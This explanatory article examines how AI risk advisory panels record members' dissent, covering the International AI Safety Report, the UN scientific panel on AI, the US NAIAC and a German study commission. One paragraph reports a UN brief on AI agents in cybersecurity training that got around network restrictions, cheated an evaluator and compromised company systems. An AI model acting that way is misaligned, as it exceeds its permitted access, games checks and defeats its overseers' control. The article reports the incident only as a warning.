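# Dissent annexes and minority reports in AI risk advisory panels

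## What is a dissent annex?

A dissent annex is a signed statement in which one or more members of an expert panel explain where they disagree with the panel's report. It appears in the report, usually at the back. A panel here means a group of experts whom a government, legislature or international body appoints to write or advise on a report. The majority text is the report's main body, published in the whole panel's name.

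Governments have long taken scientific advice in this form. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) treats a United Nations committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, as the template for international bodies of this kind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, and the UN added a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

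Appendix B of the Institute of Medicine's *Disability in America* (1991), a report on how the United States could prevent disability, is an example of a dissent annex. One of the committee's 23 members, Deborah Stone, refused to endorse the report. She argued that many recommendations had no evidence behind them, such as the call for a large university training programme in disability research, which the committee made without surveying existing programmes. She also objected that the report barely touched prenatal testing and abortion, and that the agency paying for the study, the Centers for Disease Control, had steered it away from controversy. The other 22 members replied in the same appendix that Stone had attended only two of the six full meetings, one of them in part, and so could not judge how the committee had worked. They also denied that the sponsor had applied any pressure.

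Readers can easily check the recommendations to see whether Stone is right that only 7 of the 27 would directly serve people or prevent disability. Her account of what the sponsor's representatives said in meetings is much harder to check, and readers have only her word against that of 22 members.

### How a panel produces a report

A panel's work usually has four steps: scoping, drafting, review and sign-off. The US National Academies, the private institution that included the Institute of Medicine, describe their procedure in detail, and it is a reasonable guide to how other panels work.

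A panel's scope is set before it has any members. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff and board members work out a "statement of task" with the sponsor, and this list of questions determines what expertise the committee needs. The sponsor has no control over the study after that, but much of the framing is already in place. Framing is the choice of scope, definitions, questions and emphasis that settles what a report is about before anyone writes a finding. A good part of Stone's dissent concerned framing. Staff had handed out a preliminary table of contents at the first meeting, and by her account the committee later added two chapters but never changed the basic structure. A committee can petition to change its task, but the Academies examine such petitions carefully because a committee balanced for one set of questions may be wrong for another.

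Committee members hear evidence in open meetings and then deliberate in closed ones. According to the Academies' booklet for new members, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), individual members often write chapters, but the whole committee is the author of record and the drafts stay confidential. Outsiders therefore can't see who argued for what, or which passages members disputed.

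Next, outside experts review the draft. The committee doesn't learn which reviewer made which comment. It must respond to the comments but doesn't have to agree with them, and one or two independent monitors judge whether the responses are adequate.

A panel has to deal with any remaining disagreement at sign-off. The National Academies do not release a report until every author has approved the revised draft. A member who still objects can give way, hold out for different wording, resign or dissent, and the Academies grant each member the right to issue a dissenting opinion. A dissenter challenges the institution as well as colleagues, because under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* a finished report counts as a product of the institution.

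### Consensus, majority vote and decision by the chair

Panels have three usual ways of settling a dispute over the text.

Under consensus, the panel keeps revising until no member objects. Most National Academies committees end up unanimous, though the booklet that the EPA reprinted warns members against substantially weakening their analysis to reach agreement. Members may be tempted to do so because deleting a disputed sentence is the quickest way to end an argument about it. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023), a philosopher's case for publishing scientific dissent, gives an example from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report. The scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out. The report's projection was well below what later observations showed, and readers would have had trouble guessing from the agreed figure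 that there had been a dispute.

A majority vote lets a panel keep a claim that some members reject. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) uses this rule for the scientific panel that supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act. The panel needs a simple majority of its members to send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The panel may have up to 60 experts, so a full panel could send an alert over the objections of 29. For the UN's AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a higher threshold, with an advisory council aiming for consensus on the final report and falling back on a two-thirds majority.

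The third method is to let the chair decide, with the option of a footnote or appendix for advisers who still disagree, as the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) do. This is quick, which suits a field that moves faster than a committee can negotiate. It also makes "majority text" a slightly misleading name, since the chair can publish text that most of the panel would have voted against.

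Many bodies mix the methods. The IPCC's procedures (reproduced in EPA, 2016) require it to use its best endeavours to reach consensus. If it can't reach consensus on approving a report, it must explain the differing views and, on request, record them.

### Disagreement in the field and disagreement on the panel

"Experts disagree about this" can mean two quite different things in a panel's report, and readers often run them together.

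Disagreement can refer to a dispute among researchers at large. Describing such a dispute is part of a panel's ordinary job and belongs in the majority text. According to conference slides that ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, put online, IPCC lead authors must record scientifically valid views even when they cannot be reconciled with the consensus. Panel members with opposite views on the question can all sign a description of this kind, because they can still agree that it is fair.

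A dissent records a disagreement among the panel's own members about what their report should say. For example, a member may think that the summary overstates a risk, or that the account of the field gives a fringe position too much space.

Disagreement among a panel's members is not a reliable guide to disagreement in the wider field, or vice versa. A panel can be unanimous about a deeply divided field, either because every member accepts that it is divided or because the appointing body chose members from one side. Members can also split when the science is fairly settled, for example over which risks the report should cover. So the absence of a dissent annex is weak evidence that the field agrees, and a careful survey of rival theories is weak evidence that the members were content with their report.

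A carefully drafted main text can sometimes cover disagreements among its authors, so that no separate dissent is needed. Dang describes the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The group recruited both believers and sceptics and promised to publish dissents as supplements. Nobody wrote one, because the main text covered the disagreements that remained.

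### The forms of recorded dissent

The table runs from the mildest form to the most drastic.

| Form | Who disagrees? | On what? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Unknown, possibly nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unnamed "some members" | More than one member, no names | A stated point | Sometimes a phrase |
| Vote count | How many, not always which ones | The proposal put to the vote | Not given |
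| Footnoted objection | Sometimes a name | One passage | A sentence or so |
| Member statement | The signers, if they disagree at all | Whatever they choose to raise | In their own words |
| Dissent annex | The signers | Particular parts of the report, or all of it | An argument |
| Minority report | The signers | The findings or recommendations | An argument, with rival findings or recommendations |
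| Shadow report | Its authors, who may never have sat on the panel | Anything, including the official scope | As much as they like |
| Resignation | The member who left | Often unclear | Only if the member explains |

The list is ordered by how far the objector departs from the official report, not by how much a reader learns. Resignation is the most drastic act on it, but the public learns less from a member who resigns without comment than from a two-line footnote.

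General disclaimers matter most for AI at the moment because the UN uses them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 40 members and presents its content as a broad consensus, adding that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document". The UN AI Advisory Body's earlier report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, used almost the same sentence and called the result a "majority consensus". Such a disclaimer would be about as accurate if 15 members rejected the same chapter as if one member objected to one word. The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but this mandate covers disagreement in the field. The disclaimer is the only information readers get about disagreement among the 40 members.

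Footnoted objections and vote counts at least show what the disagreement is about. A signed member statement may not be a dissent at all, since the member may only want to stress a point that the majority text treats briefly.

Dissent annexes vary with the rules that govern them. Stone's ran to several pages and attacked the report's scope, evidence and procedure. A US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, allowed far less. Under its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*, only voting members could dissent, and they had to give their names and affiliations and explain their vote against a specific recommendation in no more than one page, even if several wrote together. Because a dissent had to address a specific recommendation, there was no obvious place to object that the commission had asked the wrong questions.

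Minority reports seem to be rare even where the rules permit them. The US National Institutes of Health ran consensus panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013. By Dang's count, the panels produced more than 160 reports and only three minority reports. The panels may have mostly agreed, or the work of writing a rival report may have deterred busy volunteers, but the count alone doesn't show which.

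### An example with twelve members

Suppose that a panel of twelve must estimate the chance that a certain type of AI system causes a specified harm within ten years. Nine members say 1% and three say 20%. (The panel and its numbers are invented.)

If the report gives only the median, the reader sees 1%, because the median of twelve estimates is halfway between the sixth and seventh in order, and both are 1%. The reader will reasonably conclude that the panel thinks the harm unlikely, and won't know that a quarter of the members put the probability twenty times higher. The median would be the same if those three had said 2% or 90%. It changes only when at least half the panel gives the higher estimate. With six members at 20% the median is 10.5%, and with seven it is 20%.

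The mean does respond to the three:

(9 × 1% + 3 × 20%) ÷ 12 = 69% ÷ 12 = 5.75%

But no member of the panel believes 5.75%. The reader would see the same average if all twelve members said 5.75%, or if eleven said 1% and one said 58%. A minister would presumably want to know which kind of panel was giving the advice.

Whoever picks which of the two averages goes in the summary can largely settle the decision. Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion and a safeguard certain to prevent it costs $3 billion. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is $1 billion and the safeguard looks like a waste of money, but at 5.75% the expected loss is $5.75 billion and it looks like a bargain.

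If the panel adds a general disclaimer to the median, the reader learns only that some members may not accept some points. The reader cannot tell whether they dispute the 1% or, if they do, whether the disagreement is between 1% and 2% or between 1% and 20%.

A signed annex with reasons shows who disagrees, by how much and over what. For example, the three dissenters might give their figure and write that the other nine relied on laboratory tests of systems already on sale, while the question covers ten years of systems that nobody has built yet. Readers can then check which systems the tests covered. The two groups may have been answering different questions, in which case neither group's average means much. The names also help readers judge how independent the dissenters are. If all three work in the same laboratory and repeat one argument, they should count as less than three independent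 judgements.

The annex does not establish that 20% is right, and on its own it could lead a reader to overrate a minority of three. A chart of all twelve estimates would show the split more fairly but would leave out the reasons, so the best version of this report would probably print both the chart and the annex.

### What dissent is for

Advocates of recorded dissent give at least four reasons for it. One is that it informs the reader, as in the example above. Another is accountability. Dang wants both majority and minority positions signed, partly so that outsiders can see who supports a claim and watch for special interests.

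A third purpose is to give dissenters leverage over the draft before publication. US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found that an impressive dissent was the best prompt for refining a majority opinion, and Dang expects a similar effect on scientific panels. Stone told her committee in July 1989 that she might want to write a minority report. In their reply in the Institute of Medicine volume, the other members pointed out that many points from her July paper appear in the final text. The appendix does not show whether her warning had anything to do with this.

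The last purpose of a dissent annex is to let members keep a clear conscience. A member who can dissent does not have to choose between signing something she believes to be false and leaving the panel.

Only some of these purposes depend on anyone reading the annex. A threat to dissent can improve a draft even if the member never carries it out, and a dissent can clear a member's conscience even if it appears hundreds of pages into the report. But it won't inform a minister who reads only the summary. A dissent channel is the written rule or settled practice that lets members have their disagreement recorded. The question for AI risk panels is whether this channel keeps real disagreement in view or leaves the majority's framing in place while the objection goes unread.

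## How have international AI safety panels recorded dissent?

Two international bodies write broad assessments of AI risk for governments, and only one of their four full reports has a section for members' objections. One body produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. The section for objections is in the earliest of the four, an interim report from May 2024, and fits on one page.

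### The rules for the International AI Safety Report

The UK government published the report's principles and procedures in February 2024, with separate rules for disagreement in the field and disagreement on the panel. For the field, paragraph 8 requires the report to acknowledge "where and why" experts at large disagree and to present the debate objectively. For the panel, paragraphs 31 to 33 lay down three steps:

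1. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members of the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus on the text.
2. If members still disagree after the panel has met, the Chair decides.
3. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

By the third step the Chair has already ruled, so a note is unlikely to change the text. A member could threaten to write one earlier, but the threat carries less weight here than in the National Academies, because Bengio does not need the panel's approval. Paragraph 17 gives him the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording, so the panel does not vote on which subjects it covers.

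Only members of the Expert Advisory Panel are offered a footnote to record a differing view. Governments and international organisations nominate these members, many of whom are officials. The Chair appoints the report's writers and the senior advisers who guide them. Both groups share the credit for the report, but the procedures give them no way to record dissent.

Giving government nominees but not senior advisers the right to a dissenting footnote seems backwards if the aim is to show scientific disagreement. The senior advisers to the January 2025 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Neither had this right, but the nominee from the US Department of Commerce did. One argument for the arrangement is that writers and advisers can argue over the wording as the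 draft develops, whereas government nominees may meet only twice and then find their names in a report that other people wrote. But it means that the right to a footnote belongs mostly to people who are not doing the research.

The procedures covered only the first two publications, the interim report and the full report of January 2025. Paragraph 14 called for a review and an update before any further reports, but no update seems to have followed. The procedures are hosted on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, which records only one change since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. By then, planning for the 2026 edition was well advanced, and the notice still said that dissenting views could go into the report. Officials apparently treated the procedures as current even though they had expired under their own terms. It is unclear whether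 anyone offered the 2026 panel a footnote for dissenting views.

### Ciarán Seoighe's two entries

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists the panel's objections on page 86, under the heading "Differing views". The page follows the conclusion and a two-page note by the Chair, and comes just before the glossary. It has two entries, both from one of the panel's 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

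Seoighe's first entry is about the report's tone, which he found "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as still open, but he worried that its language would make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take less notice of the report.

His other entry asks for additions to future editions. He wanted them to assess how generative AI affects society, in areas such as the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover the range of regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. He also asked for material on human rights assessments and how they can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the lack of it "a significant omission".

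The two entries come to about 150 words. They are in reported speech ("Noted concern that...") and contain no evidence, page references or suggested rewording. They are closer to footnoted objections than to a dissent annex like Deborah Stone's. Seoighe's country appears in brackets after his name, so it is hard to tell whether he was giving his own opinion or his government's.

His complaint about tone is hard to assess without an example of a sentence he disliked. In the conclusion, the contributors list education, medicine, research and productivity among AI's likely benefits before turning to the dangers, and write that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". They also name mass unemployment, terrorism and loss of human control as the worst outcomes. A reader could find the tone balanced or gloomy.

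The complaint about coverage is easier to check, and the interim report's table of contents suggests it is about half right. The report has sections on disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, on bias, and on societal factors that make risks worse. It has no section on education or on human rights assessments. The request for regulatory approaches was harder to meet because the procedures bar the report from making policy recommendations. The report could have described the options without recommending one, but a cautious chair might well have decided to avoid both.

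Nobody answers Seoighe in the interim report, whereas Stone's colleagues had answered Stone. In his note on the two pages before Seoighe's entries, Bengio concedes that the tight schedule had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wants the next report to discuss two topics in more detail, the global "AI divide" between countries and the effect of AI on the environment, neither of which was on Seoighe's list.

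The "Differing views" page also leaves out most of what the contributors disagreed about. Three pages earlier they write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Neither of Seoighe's entries is about how capable AI will become or how likely the worst outcomes are. In the main text, the contributors report that experts have no consensus on how likely the most serious risks are or when they might occur, but they do not identify which of the 75 contributors held which view.

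Press coverage followed the report's main text. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described the range of opinion on extreme risks but did not mention Seoighe, whose disagreement was the only named one in the report. Its author either missed that disagreement or thought it too minor to include, even though the article was about disagreement. One article is weak evidence about readers in general.

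### What changed in the later editions

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), does a little to address Seoighe's complaint about tone. Its opening pages explain that it focuses on risk deliberately, and that in most applications AI helps people and organisations become more effective.

Seoighe got much less on coverage. The same pages include a warning that the report "does not aim to comprehensively assess all possible societal impacts of AI". The contents list has a new section on societal challenges for policymaking but still none on education or human rights assessments, although the chapters may touch on both. In his foreword, Bengio lists the main changes since the interim report: greater scientific rigour, more on open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) and a structure better suited to policymakers. He doesn't connect any of them with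 Seoighe's page. Some of the changes may have been a response to Seoighe, but the published record does not show it.

Seoighe stayed on the panel and is listed in both the January 2025 report and the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*. He may have been satisfied with the new edition or seen little point in repeating himself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) then moved away from what Seoighe had asked for. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote acknowledges that the 2025 report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In 2024, Bengio had promised to expand the coverage of two topics, one of which was the environment. Seoighe would probably have liked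 some parts of the new edition, such as the sections on human autonomy and on building societal resilience. For human rights, fairness and other broader concerns, however, the report is presented as a complement to assessments by others, including the UN panel.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries with a panel nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
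| Section for differing views | One page, two entries | None in the contents list | None in the contents list |
| Disclaimer | The report "does not represent" the contributors' views | Same wording | The report "does not necessarily represent" their views |
| Statement that contributors still disagree | In the conclusion | In "About this report" | Not in "About this Report" |

The table shows that the later editions have no page like Seoighe's, but someone may still have objected in a footnote. The procedures allowed footnotes as well as appendices, and a contents list would not show objections made in footnotes.

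The older disclaimer is strange if taken literally, because it means the report did not represent Bengio's views even though he had the final say on every word. Adding "necessarily" in 2026 turned it into an ordinary general disclaimer. The statement that contributors "continue to disagree" is also vague, but readers could at least learn from it that there were disagreements and that some were major. The 2026 edition's description of itself omits this statement, which is a small loss for readers.

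The panel's role also seems to have shrunk. In the 2024 procedures, its job is to advise the Chair on the report's content. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates between the full editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) added that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Bengio and colleagues repeated the sentence in the second update a month later, and it is also in the 2026 edition. It was presumably meant to make clear that no government had endorsed a policy. But Seoighe's objections were about tone, scope and regulation, and none of them would easily count as technical feedback. A member who took the new description literally might conclude that such objections were no longer part of the panel's role. The 2026 edition's account of its review process says that the writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate", but it doesn't mention noting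 the views of reviewers whose feedback they reject.

The United States had a nominee on the panel's July 2025 membership list but not on the list in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the country had declined to back the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) on Bengio's website, puts the number of nominating nations at 29. The edition itself refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate because the UN, the EU and the OECD bring the total to 32. Readers of the edition have to compare membership lists to notice that the United States is missing. The departure of the country with most of the leading AI companies may be the most important disagreement in the series, and the report gives no reason for it.

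### The UN panel and its missing rules

The UN panel has taken up much of what Seoighe wanted. Its July 2026 report has sections on education and on human rights, information and democracy. But the panel doesn't seem to have a dissent channel for its own members.

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that didn't say how the panel should get its rules of procedure. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides the rules for drafting and approving reports and for settling disputes over them. The UN's AI panel has no such plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and then apply them.

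The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had little time to record dissent. They first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The IPCC, by comparison, takes six or seven years over an assessment. The panel describes its process in the report but does not explain how it settled disagreements or whether members could record an objection. Its *FAQ* covers appointments, conflicts of interest and the secretariat's role, but not disagreement among members. The panel may have unpublished internal rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, but the July report has no section for dissent.

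Readers instead get the general disclaimer quoted earlier and one further sentence, in which the forty members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" must be a slip for "unanimous", since it describes action by one party. If so, this sentence is more informative than the disclaimer, because it is the only statement implying that at least one member disagreed with at least one finding.

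The panel does somewhat better at recording disagreement in the field. A section on evidence gaps lists seven areas where the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. For instance, it reports that economists' productivity forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks AI will create. Policymakers can use that explanation. Most of the other entries describe missing evidence, such as the lack of standard measurements of AI's environmental footprint. Experts can agree that a measurement is missing, so a list of gaps doesn't reliably show where they disagree.

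In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter report, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, on a single incident. The brief examines how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its summary, the panel calls this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control of AI, and explains that the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

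Forty AI experts would probably disagree most about probability and timing. The panel may have left these out on sound scientific grounds, since one incident is a weak basis for a forecast, or because its members could not agree on a number, as happened at the IPCC over melting ice sheets. The summary does not mention any disagreement among members, so outsiders can't tell which. The panel has promised to post revised versions of the brief and keep a list of the earlier ones, so readers will at least be able to see what changes.

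### The criticism by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but produced a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. All five authors work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that body had used a similar disclaimer.

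The quotation "no member endorses every point" misstates the panel's disclaimer. It would mean that each of the 40 members rejects something in the report. The actual sentence says only that nobody expects members to endorse everything, which could be true even if all 40 did. The misquotation makes the panel look more candid than it was, so correcting it strengthens the argument in which it appears.

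Their complaint about framing is more serious. They ask why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They write that these priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members", though they do not doubt those members' integrity. They object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the panel's membership.

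The table of contents only partly supports this claim. Of the eight headline findings in the report's second chapter, three are about how unevenly AI and the power to shape it are spread across the world, and one is about human rights. The report hardly neglects these subjects, although the headings reveal little about how much space or weight each one gets. The point about method is better supported. The panel states that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but there is no visible place for a member who would have picked different ones to say so. Outside critics can publish their own objections, as Salvaggio (2026) did to the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

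Tucker and colleagues make five proposals, three of which concern dissent. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also want it to release meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback. Where there is no consensus, they want it to set out the competing scientific views and the basis for each, using a consistent vocabulary for how confident the panel is. The panel could adopt these three proposals on its own, but the other two, on conflicts of interest and funding, need action from member states and the UN secretariat.

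The first of these would take almost no effort, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it. Publishing the deliberations is riskier, because members who expect their remarks to appear online may speak less freely or settle disputes by private email. Setting out competing views would give a better account of the field, but it might not reveal anything about the panel.

The critics also give no example of a dissent that the panel suppressed. They argue instead that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions would be expected to disagree. That is reasonable, and the slip about "unilateral" agreement also suggests disagreement, but neither shows how serious the disagreements were.

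The panel does not appear to have replied in public. The UN did respond to a separate complaint in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. That dispute was about members' interests, not how the panel treats dissent. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so the co-chairs still have some months to publish a rule.

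### How much can readers infer from silence?

How much an absence of recorded dissent tells a reader depends on how likely an unhappy member was to record one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one member of a panel has a serious objection. If the panel has a dissent channel and a member with a serious objection would use it 60% of the time, then silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 29%:

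(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 29%

If the channel exists but only one objector in ten would bother with it, silence lowers the estimate to just 47%. If there is no channel, the report will be silent whatever the members think, and the estimate should stay at 50%. (These figures are invented, and the real ones are anyone's guess.)

According to the introduction to the "Differing views" page, members with remaining differences could have them noted, and Seoighe's entries show that the offer was real. The lack of entries from the other 31 members in May 2024 therefore suggests that few of them felt strongly enough about the text to ask for a note. It does not show that they agreed with one another about AI, since they said in the same report that they did not. Nothing can be inferred from the lack of entries from the writers and senior advisers, because nobody had to offer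 them a note.

The inference is weaker for the January 2025 edition because, although the procedures still applied, no page confirms that anyone offered members the chance to record a disagreement. For the 2026 edition and the UN panel's July report, readers can infer almost nothing because they do not know whether members could have dissented. Adding a sentence stating that every member had the chance to record a disagreement, and how many did, would fix that.

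## How have national and European AI panels treated dissenting members?

A US committee printed one joint objection among mostly friendly notes from its members, and a German parliamentary commission printed 71 dissents. In Brussels and New York, unhappy panel members took their complaints to a newspaper and the city council, and an outside institute later published a rival report in New York. These differences probably depend less on how much the members disagreed than on who appointed them and which forms of dissent the rules made easy.

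### The joint statement in the US committee's first report

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the US president and the White House. The Secretary of Commerce chose its 26 members from companies, universities, unions and nonprofits. In its Year One report, NAIAC (2023) recommended 24 actions, such as filling vacant AI posts in the White House, training civil servants and reforming immigration rules for technical workers.

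Four members had wanted the committee to base its work on a framework of rights, like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House had issued in October 2022. They were Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society; Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI company; Frank Pasquale, a law professor; and Amanda Ballantyne, who worked on technology for the AFL-CIO, a federation of US unions. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) welcomed many of the committee's recommendations as answers to immediate needs. But the committee only cited the Blueprint, and the four wrote that "this is insufficient".

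They asked for a commitment to put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They wanted Congress to pass laws, beginning with basic data privacy, and they wanted audits and impact assessments that involve the public and give injured people some form of redress. They also listed gaps for the committee to fill in its next two years:

- the use of AI in the criminal legal system
- protections for workers, especially low-paid ones, whom algorithmic systems hire, monitor and fire
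- the effects of AI on vulnerable groups in areas such as care work, housing and public benefits

The complaint about rights is partly justified. The committee's introduction lists "core beliefs" about safe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice of automated decisions and access to a human, which match the Blueprint's five principles almost one for one. The majority had therefore accepted the principles in some sense, but it did little with them. Only one of the 24 actions is mainly about rights (more resources for enforcing civil rights law), and none is a general privacy law. The first action on the list is to support the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

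The committee's job was to advise the president, who cannot pass a privacy law, but elsewhere in the report it made requests of Congress, including at least $60 million for an international AI research institute.

The committee's leaders had already acknowledged the gap on criminal justice that the four dissenters raised. Miriam Vogel, the chair, and James Manyika, the vice chair and a senior vice president at Google, noted it in their opening letter. They added that the members of the law enforcement subcommittee, which Congress had required, had just been approved. The dissenters wanted the subcommittee to meet immediately, and Vogel and Manyika wrote that they were "thrilled" it would meet soon.

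### Where the committee printed it

The joint statement is on pages 70 and 71, in a section called "Committee Member Perspectives". It comes after an appendix of civil rights statutes and just before the members' biographies. NAIAC introduces the section by saying that members "generously shared" their thoughts about their service, the report and the state of AI.

Ten of the 26 members contributed seven entries to the section. The six entries other than the joint statement support the committee's work. Sayan Chakraborty of the software company Workday thanks the staff of NIST. Victoria Espinel praises the risk framework, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that governments need better ways to measure AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM writes that developers must sometimes ask "whether we should build it at all", which is arguably more radical than anything in the joint statement.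 But she doesn't direct this at the report, and she praises the committee's first year.

The joint statement works as a dissent annex, at least on the question of rights, but the committee filed it under member statements, after five supportive entries. Someone skimming the contents page would have no reason to expect an objection under that heading.

The rest of the report is inconsistent about how far the members agreed. On page 8, the committee describes the content as "the consensus of the full Committee". The acknowledgements on page 10 include a general disclaimer that the report may not represent each member's "complete opinion". Without the joint statement, readers would not know what the disclaimer referred to.

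Even with the dissent, readers learn only one side. The four dissenters write that members "hold a range of views on AI governance" and that the public "deserves to see those differences articulated", but they do not describe the other views or say who holds them. Perhaps 22 members opposed a rights framework, or perhaps a few did and the rest didn't much mind. Unlike Deborah Stone's colleagues, who replied to her in 1991, the majority did not reply, so its reasons for preferring the risk framework are missing.

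There is no sign that anybody softened the statement. It refers to evidence of AI's "societal impact" in the public draft of April 2023 and of "societal impacts and harms" in the final report.

### Did the US committee take up the objections?

Over the next 18 months the committee worked on nearly everything the four had asked for. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists 33 archived papers, and the table matches some of them to the requests.

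| Request in the joint statement | Later committee papers |
|---|---|
| A rights-based framework | A recommendation on using NIST's risk framework "with a Rights-Respecting Approach" (October 2023); proceedings on civil society and human rights (October 2024) |
| Work on criminal justice | A first report and roadmap from the law enforcement subcommittee (February 2024); recommendations on field tests of police AI tools (September 2024) |
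| Privacy protections | A recommendation on data and privacy in government civil rights work (May 2024) |
| Accountability for AI systems | Recommendations on reporting adverse events (November 2023) and on public reporting about high-risk AI (May 2024) |
| Protections for workers | Proceedings on "just transitions" for workers (October 2024) |

The two-page statement at the back of the report seems to have achieved a lot, but it was not the only cause of what followed. The law enforcement subcommittee would have met anyway. ChatGPT and its competitors also kept AI in the news throughout 2023, and the committee had two years left to run and would have written more in any case.

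If the four influenced the committee, they most likely did so in its work on rights. By October 2023, the committee had a working group on rights-respecting AI. The group wrote a paper on how to apply the risk framework, and the full committee issued a recommendation with nearly the same title in the same month. The title combines the framework, which the majority favoured, with the minority's main demand, so it reads like a compromise. If the four helped to bring it about, they may have done so mainly by staying on the committee and arguing in meetings. Their printed statement made their demands public, but it is hard to say how much that added.

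Of the four members' requests, the one for worker protections fared worst. The committee instead recommended campaigns on AI literacy and career skills. The closest match to what the four asked for is a record of proceedings, the only entry that NIST marks as unavailable online. Readers have to ask for a copy by email, and the address given appears to contain a typing error.

The committee also issued a statement on AI and existential risk in October 2023. NIST lists it as "non-decisional", along with findings on the potential future risks of AI from the same month. That label is a poor guide to how far the members agreed, because NIST also applies it to the Year One report, which contains 24 recommended actions and which the committee called a consensus. The list gives no vote counts and does not show whether anyone on the committee objected to the statement.

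The list of the committee's papers covers those published by 21 January 2025, the day after the change of president, and most of its links lead to copies in the Internet Archive. NIST still gives a contact address for the committee, but the newest papers on the list are from October 2024. Data & Society has its own page for the joint statement, so the dissent is a little easier to find than the report it came from.

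### Germany's 71 special votes

The Bundestag, the German parliament, ran a study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020. Half of the commission's 38 members were MPs and half were outside experts. They met 94 times, counting the meetings of six project groups on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. According to the Bundestag's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, each group wrote its own report, and the members then jointly chose topics common to all the groups for a general section.

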